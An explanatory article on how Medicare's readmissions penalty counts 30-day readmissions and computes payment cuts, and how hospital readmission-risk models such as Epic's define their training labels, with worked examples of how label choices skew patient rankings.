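# What hospital readmission predictors optimize under Medicare's readmissions penalty

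## How does Medicare's readmissions penalty work, and what does it count?

A hospital readmission is a return to inpatient care soon after an earlier hospital stay. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Since October 1, 2012, it has cut its payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted within 30 days more often than expected. The cut comes from the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP, or "the penalty"), which Congress created in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates each hospital's cut once a year.

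Many hospitals also use readmission predictors, which are models that score each patient's risk of readmission so that staff can direct follow-up calls, home visits or other help to the patients with the highest scores. These models mostly use insurance claims or electronic health records. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, a review of commonly used predictors, considered methods ranging from linear models to deep learning.

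Developers train a predictor on past patients whose outcomes are known, and the recorded outcome it learns to predict is called the label. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for what the hospital wants to know, such as which patients will deteriorate after discharge or would benefit from extra help. AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can have a high AUC even if its label is a poor proxy, because AUC measures only how well the scores match the label. The usefulness of a model trained on readmissions as Medicare counts them therefore depends heavily on Medicare's counting rules.

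### Why a return became a sign of poor care

Medicare pays hospitals a single amount for each inpatient case, based on the diagnosis, the treatment and the severity of the illness, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). It usually pays again if the patient is readmitted. Before the penalty, a hospital that discharged patients with confusing prescriptions and no follow-up appointment therefore lost no money when they returned, and might even have made some.

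The other part is a claim that hospitals can improve the quality of care. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, the agency's description of the program, notes that readmission rates differ across the country. It treats the difference as room for hospitals to improve by communicating better, coordinating care and involving patients and their families in planning the discharge. CMS made a similar case when it decided in 2026 to add sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) to the program. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, a summary by an association of hospital finance managers, lists care coordination, medication checks, patient education and timely follow-up as the remedies CMS had in mind.

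The penalty is based on a comparison between hospitals. If one hospital's patients return more often than similar patients elsewhere, CMS attributes the difference to the hospital. Any particular return may be nobody's fault, since very sick people can come back even after excellent care. CMS's inference depends on two assumptions: that the adjustment for how sick patients were is adequate, and that a recorded readmission means roughly the same thing from one hospital to the next. The second assumption gets less attention but is weaker, partly because of how hospitals bill.

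### Inpatient and observation status

A patient who spends two nights in a hospital bed may still be an outpatient under Medicare. Medicare's guide for patients, *Inpatient or outpatient hospital status affects your costs*, says a patient becomes an inpatient when the hospital formally admits them with a doctor's order. Without that order, a patient who receives emergency care, tests, X-rays or outpatient surgery remains an outpatient.

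An observation stay is a hospital stay that the hospital bills as outpatient care. It often runs overnight and may look no different to the patient from an inpatient stay, according to Medicare Interactive's consumer guide *Outpatient Hospital Services*. If observation lasts more than 24 hours, the hospital must give the patient a notice explaining that they are an outpatient.

Hospitals commonly put observation patients in ordinary wards, though some have a small unit for them beside the emergency department. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, a critique of the penalty, cites an analysis in which hospitalists (doctors who specialize in the care of hospital patients) provided 59% of observation care and emergency department staff provided 5%.

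The doctor's order sets the patient's status at first, but the hospital may change it to observation if it decides that the patient's symptoms do not meet Medicare's criteria for inpatient care, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's guide for patients, *Know Your Hospital Status*. Medicare Part A pays for inpatients and Part B for outpatients, the patient's own costs differ between the two, and a patient under observation lacks coverage for a stay in a skilled nursing facility afterwards. The status also affects the readmissions penalty, so hospitals have a hand in a decision that affects their own penalties. Whether they have used it to reduce those penalties is disputed.

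### The counting rule

CMS counts readmissions from claims, the bills that providers and insurers send it, and the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. Find an index admission, the first hospital stay, whose discharge starts the clock. The patient is a Medicare beneficiary aged 65 or over who leaves an acute care hospital alive after an inpatient stay for one of the target conditions. At present these are heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease), coronary artery bypass surgery, and elective first-time replacement of a hip or knee.
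2. Open a window of 30 days from the date of discharge.
3. Search the window for an admission to the same hospital or to any other acute care hospital in the program. The diagnosis does not matter.
4. Keep the return only if the hospital billed it as an inpatient stay.
5. Discard the return if its codes mark it as planned.

CMS counts every readmission that remains after the exclusions against the hospital of the index admission, even when the patient was readmitted to a different hospital.

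An unplanned readmission counts whatever the diagnosis. If someone goes home after a heart attack and is readmitted with a broken hip on day 20, that counts as a heart attack readmission. This does not fit perfectly with the law behind the program, which calls for measures that exclude readmissions unrelated to the first stay. But the regulation, eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, gives planned readmissions and transfers between hospitals as its examples of "unrelated", and CMS has stayed close to those examples. A practical advantage of counting every diagnosis is that nobody has to judge from a bill whether a fall at home was related to a new heart drug.

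Not every stay for a target condition qualifies as an index admission, and the criteria vary by measure. For the new sepsis measure, according to HFMA's summary, CMS excludes patients who left against medical advice, went to a hospice, moved to another acute care hospital, or lacked Medicare enrollment in the 12 months before the stay or the 30 days after it.

Repeated stays need a further rule. Quality Reporting Center's *Overview of the FY 2024 Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP)* (2023) is the transcript of a webinar in which a CMS contractor took hospitals through the method, and the Quality Reporting Center also published written answers to the audience's questions. Within a single measure, according to those answers, an admission that falls within 30 days of an index discharge cannot start a new clock. Across measures it can. (For bypass surgery CMS counts only the patient's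 first qualifying operation in the period.)

Suppose a man goes home after pneumonia, returns on day 12 with heart failure, goes home on day 16, and returns with heart failure on day 36. The second stay is a readmission under the pneumonia measure and an index admission under the heart failure measure, so the third stay also counts as a readmission, 20 days into the new window. If all three stays had been for heart failure, the second would count as a readmission but would not start a new window. The third would then be a new index admission and not a readmission, even if the man's health were the same in both cases.

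If a patient leaves and returns to the same hospital on the same day for the same condition, Medicare requires the hospital to combine the two stays into one claim, so the return does not count as a readmission. A same-day return for a different condition does count.

The last step, discarding planned returns, uses an algorithm that a Yale research center developed with CMS. The center's report, YNHHSC/CORE (2013), describes four lists of codes. The first two contain procedures and diagnoses that always make a return planned. The third contains procedures that may or may not be planned, and the fourth contains acute diagnoses that rule out a plan. A return with a procedure from the third list is planned unless its main diagnosis is on the fourth. *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model* (a 2026 paper on a predictor for cancer surgery patients)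 reports that version 4.0 always counts transplant surgery, maintenance chemotherapy and rehabilitation as planned. It counts an admission for acute illness or a complication of treatment as unplanned, even if the patient has a procedure during the stay that could have been scheduled. The algorithm ignores the index admission and uses only the codes that the readmitting hospital assigned to the second stay.

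Hospitals get 30 days each year to check CMS's calculations before the payment cut takes effect. They cannot correct the underlying claims or add new ones during that period, so the penalty is based on the claims already submitted, even if they contain errors.

### What escapes the count

The rows below illustrate the rule with borderline cases. Each describes something that might happen to a patient who has gone home after an inpatient stay for heart failure.

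| Event after discharge | Counted readmission? |
|---|---|
| Inpatient admission on day 9 to a different hospital in the program, for a broken hip | Yes |
| Two nights in a ward on day 9, billed as observation | No, the stay is outpatient care |
| Emergency department visit on day 9, home the same evening | No, there was no admission |
| Inpatient admission on day 9 to a Veterans Affairs hospital | No, the hospital is outside the program |
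| Inpatient admission on day 20 for a transplant | No, the return is planned |
| Inpatient admission on day 31 for worsening heart failure | No, the window has closed |
| Death at home on day 9 | No, there was no return |

The penalty doesn't count a return to the hospital within 30 days if either the first stay or the return was an observation stay. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* estimates that this excludes about 23% of 30-day return hospitalizations overall and 18% for the target conditions.

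As the last row shows, a patient who dies at home on day 9 adds nothing to the count of readmissions, just like a patient who recovers at home. Medicare holds hospitals accountable for deaths through 30-day mortality measures in a separate payment program, and it also reports a broader measure of days spent back in acute care. The readmissions penalty uses neither, so a developer who adopts its definition as a label captures readmissions but not deaths or total days back in acute care.

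### From the count to the payment

CMS does not fine hospitals per readmission. It first calculates an excess readmission ratio for each hospital and each condition:

excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions ÷ expected readmissions

CMS calculates both "predicted" and "expected" readmissions after the fact, from claims for discharges that are already years old. Neither is a forecast of what will happen to a patient, though both terms, especially "predicted", can suggest one. CMS uses a hierarchical logistic regression, which estimates each patient's probability of readmission from the patient's own risk factors plus an effect for the hospital. The risk factors include age, other diseases and signs of frailty, which CMS takes from claims for the index stay and for up to 12 months before it.

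Let x be a patient's risk factors, b the model's weights on them, and a the hospital effect. The patient's log-odds of readmission are a + b·x. To get the expected number of readmissions, CMS sets a to the value for an average hospital, converts the log-odds to a probability for each patient the hospital treated, and adds up the probabilities. To get the predicted number, it repeats the calculation with the hospital's own value of a, estimated from its actual readmissions. The ratio of predicted to expected readmissions is above 1 if the hospital does worse than an average hospital would with the same patients, and below 1 if it does better.

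So a hospital's "predicted" readmission rate is roughly its actual rate after smoothing. The smoothing matters for small hospitals, because a hierarchical model pulls the estimate for a hospital with few cases toward the average, since a bad run of ten patients may be bad luck. "Predicted" here does not refer to the scores a readmission predictor gives individual patients, and a hospital that uses no such predictor still has a predicted readmission rate.

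From the ratio to the payment, the method has four more steps.

CMS sorts hospitals into five peer groups of about equal size, according to the share of their Medicare stays in which the patient also had full benefits from Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It then finds the median ratio in each group for each condition. A condition contributes to the penalty only if the hospital's ratio is above its group's median and the hospital had at least 25 eligible discharges. For each condition that qualifies,

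contribution = (ratio − peer-group median) × condition's share of base payments × neutrality modifier

The base payments are what Medicare pays per case before most add-ons. The penalty does not reduce the extra payments for teaching, for serving many poor patients or for unusually costly cases, according to MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The neutrality modifier is a single national number that keeps Medicare's total savings the same as they would have been without peer groups. CMS adds up the contributions, caps the total at 3%, and cuts the base payment by that percentage for every traditional Medicare discharge in the fiscal year, regardless of why the patient was hospitalized.

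A hypothetical hospital receives $50 million a year in base payments, 10% of them for heart failure. Its heart failure ratio is 1.08, and the median in its peer group is 0.99. The difference of 0.09, multiplied by 10%, gives a reduction of 0.9%, or about $450,000 before the neutrality modifier. If its pneumonia ratio is 1.03 against a median of 1.00, and pneumonia makes up 8% of payments, that adds 0.24%, or $120,000. A heart attack ratio of 0.90 would neither add to the penalty nor reduce it, because CMS ignores conditions whose ratios are below the median. The penalty is capped at 3% of base payments, or $1.5 million, which heart failure alone would reach only at a ratio of 1.29.

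The regulation defines the ratio as "not less than 1.0", but the official webinar compares ratios below 1.0 with the median like any others. According to the webinar, a hospital with a ratio of 0.995 does better than the national average but still pays a penalty if the median of its group is 0.99.

The same invented hospital can illustrate how much one counted readmission costs in penalties. Say Medicare pays it $8,000 for each heart failure stay. Its $5 million a year in heart failure payments then covers 625 stays, or 1,250 over the two years of data now used for each penalty. If 20% of such patients would return at an average hospital, the expected number is 250, and one fewer return lowers the ratio by about 1/250, or 0.004. That reduces one year's penalty by 0.004 × 10% × $50 million, or $20,000. Because the two-year windows overlap, each discharge counts toward two successive penalties,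 so the total reduction is about $40,000. That is five times the payment for the original stay, and the multiple is one divided by the expected readmission rate.

The real figure will be lower because the smoothing absorbs part of any change, and it is zero for a hospital well below the median or well past the cap. The hospital also forgoes the payment for the second stay. But for a hospital in between, whether a return counts can involve more money than that payment. The penalty calculation is the same whether the patient stayed well, went to observation, or came back on day 31.

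### How the definition has changed

Medicare's readmissions penalty started in 2012 and is still recognizably the same in 2026, despite many changes. Medicare's fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2013 began in October 2012.

| Fiscal year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The penalty begins with heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and a cap of 1% |
| 2014 | The cap rises to 2% |
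| 2015 | The cap rises to 3%; COPD and hip and knee replacement join |
| 2017 | Bypass surgery joins; the pneumonia measure widens to take in aspiration pneumonia and some sepsis cases |
| 2019 | Peer-group medians replace a common threshold of 1.0 |
| 2023 | CMS leaves pneumonia out of the calculation for one year because of COVID-19 |
| 2027 | Medicare Advantage patients enter the count; the data window shrinks from three years to two |
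| 2030 | Sepsis begins to affect payments |

The peer groups came from the 21st Century Cures Act, which responded to a long-standing complaint that hospitals with many poor patients were being penalized for circumstances outside the hospital. The groups changed which hospitals pay a penalty and how much, but not which readmissions count.

The amendment for fiscal 2027 adds patients in Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version of Medicare that now covers more than half of all beneficiaries, to the ratios. Previously, CMS calculated the ratios from traditional Medicare patients alone. The cut itself still applies only to traditional Medicare payments. According to the Illinois hospital association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*, the fiscal 2027 penalties are based on discharges from July 2023 through June 2025. CMS published the final rule for the change in August 2025, so hospitals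 did not know for certain that their Medicare Advantage patients would count until after all of those patients had been discharged.

Hospitals know in advance that sepsis readmissions will count toward the penalty. These readmissions will first affect payments in fiscal 2030, based on discharges from July 2026 through June 2028, a period that has already begun. For fiscal 2028 and 2029, CMS will send hospitals confidential reports estimating what the measure would cost them.

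### How many hospitals pay

Medicare is penalizing 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, according to CMS data reported in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Parduhn, 2026). The year before, it penalized 2,304 hospitals, or 78%. Maryland's hospitals are exempt under an agreement with the state, and the program excludes small rural "critical access" hospitals and Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals.

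Most of the cuts are modest. *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives preliminary figures for fiscal 2026 in which 70.1% of hospitals have a penalty below 1% and 8.1% have one of 1% or more. For fiscal 2027, before it had the final results, CMS estimated that penalties would come to 0.48% of payments to penalized hospitals. That would be $240,000 for the invented hospital above.

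The formula makes a high figure like 80% nearly inevitable, so the figure is not in itself a verdict on American hospitals, though Parduhn's article calls the rise part of a "worrying trend". Every year, about half of the hospitals in a peer group will be above its median for any given condition, and being above it for a single condition is enough for a penalty. If a hospital had an independent 50% chance of being above the median for each of the six conditions, only one hospital in 64 would avoid a penalty. In practice more hospitals avoid one, because a hospital that does badly on one condition tends to do badly on others, and many have too few cases for some of the measures. But even if readmissions fell by half everywhere, most hospitals would still pay something, and each would still have a reason to bring its own count below that of its peers.

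## Which outcomes were hospital readmission models built to predict?

Most developers of readmission predictors use Medicare's 30-day window, but they follow the rest of the penalty's definition much less consistently. Health systems differ in whether their models ignore observation stays, planned returns and returns to other hospitals, partly because some data are missing and partly because hospitals wanted to know different things.

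### Scores before and after the penalty

LACE, one of the most established readmission scores, is older than Medicare's penalty and comes from Canada. The name stands for its four inputs: length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity (the patient's other diseases) and emergency department visits. It predicts death or unplanned readmission within 30 days, according to *Electronic medical record-based multicondition models* (Amarasingham, Velasco and colleagues, 2015), which used it as a benchmark. Clalit, an Israeli health organization, has used a score called PREADM since 2012 to choose patients for extra help. *Identifying patients at highest-risk*, a study of when best to apply that score, also uses a 30-day window and counts emergency returns to an internal medicine ward at any hospital in Israel.

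Researchers first chose the 30-day window as a compromise, according to Grossman Liu, Rogers and colleagues (2021) in *Published models that predict hospital readmission*. A longer window captures more returns to analyze but makes it less likely that a given return was related to the first stay. A model's 30-day window therefore does not show that its developer copied it from the penalty.

The number of models published each year rose around the time of the penalty. Grossman Liu and colleagues appraised 81 models against a checklist of expert recommendations called CAMPR. Of these, 26 were published between 1985 and 2010 and 55 between 2011 and 2015, an increase from about one a year to 11 a year. They link the growth to the penalty. That is plausible, since the penalty gave hospitals a new financial reason to want such models, but the timing isn't enough to establish the cause. Hospitals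 were also adopting electronic records in those years, which gave developers data they had previously lacked.

Most of the models with a stated purpose were for finding patients to help. Developers built 46 of the 81 for that, 15 for comparing hospitals and two for both, and gave no purpose for the other 18. The models resemble the penalty's definition only in part:

- 63 models (78%) used the 30-day window.
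- 39 models (48%) did not explicitly exclude planned returns.
- 75 models (93%) looked for returns at only one institution.

The first figure is probably inflated because Zhou (2016), one of the two reviews that supplied the models, included only models that predicted unplanned readmission within 28 or 30 days. That restriction makes the second figure more surprising. Even among the 55 newer models, 25 did not explicitly exclude planned readmissions, though some developers may have excluded them without reporting it.

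Huang, Talwar and colleagues (2021) reviewed 43 US studies published between 2015 and 2019 in *Application of machine learning in predicting hospital readmissions*. The outcome was readmission within 30 days in 36 of them, but only seven studies focused on a narrower group of readmissions, such as unplanned ones. The median AUC was 0.68.

Many published models are never used in hospitals. When Grossman Liu and colleagues surveyed the models' developers, 14 replied, and only seven said any institution was using their model.

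### Duke's use of Epic's model

Duke University Health System in North Carolina is one of the places where hospital wards began using a readmission predictor. Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020) describe the deployment in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record ... Decision Support Tool*. Duke has three hospitals with about 1,500 beds in total and keeps its patient records in software from Epic Systems. Its earlier risk score became available only after discharge, too late for ward staff to act on it. Duke considered building a machine learning model or buying one from another vendor. In November 2017, it switched on Epic's "Unplanned readmission model version 1", which came with its records software.

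The software calculates a score from 0 to 100 every four hours during the stay. It uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, medications, orders and earlier use of health care. Doctors and case managers see the score in their patient lists, colored red for high risk, yellow for medium and green for low. Duke set the threshold for red at the top quarter of scores because it judged that staff could help about that many patients.

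Epic built the model with LASSO, a kind of regression that drops weak predictors. Let y be 1 for a past patient whose record shows a readmission and 0 for any other patient. Let p be the probability that the model gives that patient, which depends on the patient's data and on a set of weights b. For a yes-or-no outcome, LASSO chooses the weights that minimize

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ |b|

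The first sum, over patients, gets larger as the probabilities move away from the recorded outcomes. The second, over the weights, adds a positive amount for every weight that isn't zero. Variables that barely improve the fit therefore drop out, and a higher λ removes more variables. The definition of a readmission affects the fit through y. If a patient came back for two nights under observation and the developer doesn't count observation stays, y is 0, and the fitting lowers the predicted risk for similar patients.

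Duke evaluated the model on 112,409 adult discharges from 2018 and 2019, using each patient's highest score during the stay. The AUC was between 0.716 and 0.760 at the three hospitals. It was lower, 0.676 to 0.695, on the general medicine services, where staff were using the score to plan discharges.

The positive predictive value, meaning the share of patients with red scores who were readmitted, was about 0.22 to 0.25. That is roughly double the 10% to 12% readmission rate among all patients, but at least three in four patients with red scores did not have a counted readmission. If a quarter of patients had red scores, as Duke intended, they would have accounted for about half of the readmissions Duke counted.

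Duke defined readmission much as the penalty does. It counted inpatient returns within 30 days of discharge, but excluded returns that CMS's algorithm classified as planned and returns for psychiatric or rehabilitation care. It also excluded most cancer patients who had not had surgery when selecting index admissions.

Duke's evaluation included adults of any age, with any insurer and almost any condition, a much broader group than the patients covered by the penalty. But it counted only readmissions to Duke's own three hospitals, because finding the others would have required claims data from insurers. If a Medicare patient with heart failure left Duke and was readmitted at a competitor's hospital a week later, CMS would count that against Duke, but Duke's own evaluation would count the patient as not readmitted.

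### The label Epic trained on

Duke's definition was for checking the model. Epic had already trained it, on a different label.

Lucerne Cantonal Hospital in Switzerland tested the model before using it routinely. Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues (2021) report in *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* that Epic took its definition of an unplanned readmission from a 2015 CMS document. The document described an all-cause readmission measure for the Value-Based Payment Modifier, a separate Medicare program that adjusted payments to doctors. Epic then widened the group to patients aged 1 to 100 with any insurer, including those who had left against medical advice.

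The label therefore came from CMS, though not from the readmissions penalty itself. It has the penalty's 30-day window and a similar rule for identifying planned returns from procedure and diagnosis codes, but it isn't limited to the penalty's short list of target conditions. Epic also trained on the hospitals' own data, which, like Duke's, left out returns to outside hospitals.

Hwang and colleagues do not say whether an observation stay could count as a readmission in Epic's training data. It probably could not, since they describe the data as inpatient encounters and CMS's readmission measures generally cover inpatient admissions. A hospital would have to ask Epic to be sure.

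Other facts about the model's origins are unclear. Gallagher and colleagues say that Epic derived it from data from four hospitals, while Hwang and colleagues say that the data covered 26 hospitals and more than 275,000 inpatient encounters. Hwang and colleagues also say in one place that Epic developed the model in 2015 and in another that the data came from 2016. Neither paper explains the difference in the number of hospitals. The two may be describing different stages of development, or one of them may be wrong.

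The inputs are better documented. Epic did not permit Duke to list the model's variables, but Hwang and colleagues published them a year later, without the weights. Several of the 27 variables describe what staff did rather than how sick the patient was. They include whether the patient has a future outpatient appointment, whether anyone tested the patient's phosphate level, and whether staff ordered restraints or an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Duke's team suspected that the electrocardiogram order added little at their hospitals, since nearly every inpatient there has one.

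Lucerne tested the model against another definition: an unscheduled return to the same hospital that required treatment within 12 hours. About 5% of its patients had one, compared with 16.9% in Epic's development data. The AUC was 0.692, slightly below the 0.703 of LACE+, an extended version of LACE. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the complexity of Epic's model may have made it perform worse at a new hospital, but Lucerne had also changed the outcome, translated the diagnosis and drug codes, and dropped a variable. A single AUC can't separate these effects.

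### What other health systems counted

In Dallas, Amarasingham and colleagues had the data on returns to other hospitals that Duke lacked. They studied 39,604 patients discharged from seven hospitals and used a data service from the local hospital council to find non-elective readmissions to any of 75 hospitals in North Texas. Their main model predicts either a non-elective readmission or death from any cause within 30 days. In that period, 5,142 patients were readmitted, 1,169 died, and 6,022 had at least one of these outcomes. A label that records only readmissions would therefore miss the deaths of 880 patients who were never readmitted in that period.

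The Dallas team knew the official definition but chose to predict a different outcome. It also fitted a model for readmission alone with the same variables, and that model's AUC at discharge was 0.68, compared with 0.71 for the combined outcome. The discharges date from November 2009 to October 2010, before the penalty took effect. The paper appeared in 2015, however, and cites the penalty as one reason hospitals want such models.

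Hospitals across Maine can see each other's records through a shared health information exchange. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Development, Validation and Deployment of a Real Time ... Readmission Risk Assessment Tool*, used it to predict inpatient returns to any member hospital, for patients of every age and insurer. They cite the penalty's definition, but their description of the outcome doesn't mention removing planned returns. The AUC was 0.86 on the data from 2012 and 0.72 on new patients in 2013, and the exchange then put the model into daily use. When the team sorted the highest-risk cases of 2013 into clusters, the largest cluster consisted mostly of patients aged 35 or under, whom the penalty doesn't cover.

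Cleveland Clinic uses the same records software as Duke, but in April 2017, seven months before Duke switched on Epic's model, it installed a score it had built itself. Misra-Hebert, Felix and colleagues (2022) describe the score in *Implementation Experience with a 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk Score*. The developers included observation patients in the data, and observation status is one of the model's 18 variables. The score predicts a return to any Cleveland Clinic hospital within 30 days. The paper implies but does not state that a return under observation counts. Across 600,872 discharges between April 2017 and September 2020, 15.9% of patients returned, and the AUC was 0.69.

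Developers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) built a model to predict any admission to an affiliated hospital within 30 days, under either inpatient or observation status. The first stay could also be under either status. Of 147,358 stays between 2016 and 2021, 13.9% were followed by a readmission. The model's AUC was 0.783 on patients from 2021. UCSF had not yet deployed the model when it reported these results.

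Kaiser Permanente, which is both an insurer and a hospital system, wrote its own rule for which returns to treat as non-elective. Escobar, Plimier and colleagues (2019) set it out in *Multiyear Rehospitalization Rates and Hospital Outcomes in an Integrated Health Care System*, a study of trends at 21 hospitals in Northern California. A return is non-elective if it meets any of three conditions:

- It began in the emergency department.
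- Its main diagnosis is one that good outpatient care can often keep out of the hospital.
- It began in an outpatient clinic and the patient was severely ill.

The rule depends partly on laboratory results and vital signs, which payment claims do not contain. Kaiser's researchers took the rule from their earlier modeling work. Kaiser Permanente says the predictor behind its follow-up program dates from 2015.

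The table compares these outcomes with the penalty's. All of them use a window of 30 days.

| Setting | Returns that count | Observation returns count? | Hospitals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's penalty | Unplanned, by CMS's algorithm | No | Any acute care hospital in the program |
| Epic version 1 (training) | Unplanned, adapted from another CMS measure | Probably not | Each hospital's own records |
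| Duke (evaluation) | Unplanned, by CMS's algorithm | No | Three Duke hospitals |
| Dallas | Non-elective; the main model adds deaths | Not specified | 75 hospitals in North Texas |
| Maine | Any inpatient return | No | Members of the state exchange |
| Cleveland Clinic | Any return | Apparently | Its own hospitals |
| UCSF | Any return | Yes | Affiliated hospitals |
| Kaiser Permanente | Non-elective, by its own rule | Yes, with a separate tally | 21 hospitals in Northern California |

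Suppose a woman goes home after treatment for heart failure, becomes breathless on day 9, and spends two nights under observation in the hospital that discharged her. UCSF would count this as a readmission, as would Kaiser if she came in through the emergency department. Duke would not, so a model trained on Duke's definition would learn from her record that similar patients do not return to the hospital.

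### How much of this was a choice

Most developers could not count readmissions to other hospitals because they lacked linked records, which explains why 93% of the models in the CAMPR appraisal covered a single institution. Developers in Dallas and Maine could count them because they had access to records already linked across many hospitals.

Observation stays appear in the hospital's own records, so any hospital that can count inpatient returns can count these too, as UCSF and Kaiser did. *Aiming to Improve Readmissions Through InteGrated Hospital Transitions (AIRTIGHT)* describes a trial of follow-up care at a large health system. The trial also counted observation stays, adding them to CMS's definition of a non-elective readmission to make the outcome "more patient-centered".

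There are decent reasons to use Medicare's definition of readmission as the label. A hospital that wants to lower its penalty benefits from predicting exactly the returns that raise it. CMS's rule for planned returns is public and ready to use, so adopting it saves work and lets the hospital compare its results with official figures. An inpatient return may also be more serious, on average, than an observation stay. These reasons justify the label if the aim is to predict readmissions as Medicare counts them. They are weaker if the aim is to find patients who will get worse at home, because the woman in the example got worse regardless of how the hospital billed her second stay.

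For many hospitals, though, a vendor chose the outcome. Duke compared several products on quality, cost and ease of use, and the one it selected, from Epic, had already been trained to predict a particular outcome. Duke could choose the definition it used to evaluate the model, but Epic or Duke would have had to retrain the model to change what it predicted.

In the same Kaiser data, a developer would have seen the outcome become rarer by counting only inpatient returns, but more common by also counting returns under observation. Between the year from June 2010 and the period from 2015 to 2017, the share of hospital stays followed by a non-elective inpatient return fell from 11.1% to 10.3%, while the share followed by a non-elective return under observation rose from 1.2% to 2.9%. The share followed by either rose from 12.0% to 12.6%. (These combined rates are a little lower than the sums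 of the separate rates, presumably because some patients had both kinds of return.) These are raw rates, and Kaiser's patients were getting sicker, so the increase in the combined rate does not mean that care got worse.

### Predictors in 2025 and 2026

The accuracy figures above describe models from 2021 or earlier. Methods have advanced since, but outcome definitions have not become more uniform. *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions Among General Internal Medicine Patients* (Sharda, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine US studies published up to 2023 but did not pool their results, partly because the studies defined their outcomes differently.

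The review does report gains from newer methods. In one study of national data from 2014, a neural network had an AUC of 0.64 for heart failure and 0.68 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 and 0.63 for a hierarchical logistic regression. Another study used software to extract social risk factors from doctors' notes after a heart attack, and found no improvement. That software followed hand-written rules, so the result is weak evidence about what a current language model could extract from the same notes.

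A language model can predict readmission from a whole discharge summary instead of a few dozen coded fields. Its developers still have to supply a recorded outcome for every past patient in the training data, and must decide whether a return under observation counts as a readmission. In the LASSO formula above, a language model would replace the calculation of p but leave y, the recorded outcome, unchanged. It could therefore predict Medicare's count more accurately than version 1 does and still miss the same patients.

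Some new models still use CMS's definition. The developers of the 2026 predictor for cancer surgery patients used version 4.0 of the agency's algorithm for planned readmissions. Kaiser, by contrast, began a randomized test in 2022 of a score that estimates how much follow-up help would benefit a patient, not how likely the patient is to be readmitted.

Hwang and colleagues describe the training outcome for version 1 of Epic's readmission model. Epic may have trained a later version on a different outcome, with data from different years and hospitals, and hospitals can't detect such a change from an AUC. A hospital that uses the model needs to know which version it has and how Epic defined that version's training outcome, including how Epic treated observation stays and returns to other hospitals.

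For fiscal 2027, the penalty adds Medicare Advantage patients. This brings the group it counts a little closer to the one covered by hospital models such as Duke's and Cleveland Clinic's, which already included patients with every kind of insurance.

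## What does a model trained on counted readmissions learn?

A predictor's score estimates the probability of the label, whatever the hospital hopes the score means. This follows from the loss that developers minimize, such as the first sum in the LASSO formula. Take 100 past patients who are identical in every input, 20 of whom have a counted readmission. The model has to give all 100 the same probability p, and their total loss is

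−[20 log p + 80 log(1 − p)]

which is smallest at p = 0.20. Suppose five of the other 80 also came back, but spent two nights under observation. The label is 0 for those five, so the best p is still 0.20, although 25 of the 100 returned. A million more such patients would make the estimate more precise and leave it at 0.20.

### Three probabilities in one score

If the label follows the penalty's definition, the score is approximately a product:

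score = r × a × u

- r is the chance that the patient has an acute return that appears in the training data.
- a is the chance that the hospital bills such a return as inpatient care.
- u is the chance that CMS's algorithm then classes the return as unplanned.

All three vary from patient to patient. (The formula assumes at most one return per patient. Someone who comes back twice has two chances of a counted readmission.)

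Even r is lower than the chance that a patient gets sick enough to need the hospital. Duke's data leave out returns to other hospitals, so r is low for a patient who lives closer to one of them. It is also low for a patient who is likely to die at home. Gallagher and colleagues excluded patients who died during the first stay from Duke's evaluation, but not those who died after it. If the model gave a low score to a patient who then died at home on day 9, that score would count as a success in the evaluation.

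The product leaves out an error in the other direction. If the algorithm fails to recognize an elective return as planned, the label is 1 although nothing acute happened. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a general formula that covers both errors:

recorded probability = (1 − m) × t + f × (1 − t)

Here t is the probability of the true event, m is the chance that a true event goes unrecorded, and f is the chance that the records show an event that did not happen. If the true event is an acute return, t is r, 1 − m is a × u, and f is small. Recovering t from the score requires m and f for each kind of patient, and a hospital that tracks only counted readmissions knows neither.

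### Two patients

Patient A has a 30% chance of an acute return, and the hospital admits 90% of such patients when they come back. Patient B has a 40% chance of an acute return, but the hospital admits only 60% of patients like B and keeps the rest under observation. B might tend to return with chest pain, for example, which hospitals often investigate without a formal admission. If nobody's return looks planned, u is 1 and the scores are

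A: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

B: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

The model ranks patient A first, although patient B is more likely to return to the hospital. If the hospital has one place left in its follow-up program, patient A gets it.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. Out of 1,000 patients like A, about 270 will have a counted readmission, and out of 1,000 like B, about 240 will, as the scores predict. In a population split evenly between the two types, this ranking has an AUC of 0.52 for counted readmissions. Its AUC for acute returns is 0.45, which is worse than guessing, but a hospital that evaluates the model only on counted readmissions would not calculate that figure.

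The order is wrong because the patients differ more in their chance of admission (0.90 is 1.5 times 0.60) than in their chance of returning (0.40 is 1.33 times 0.30). If the hospital admitted 70% of patients like B, B would score 0.28 and rank first.

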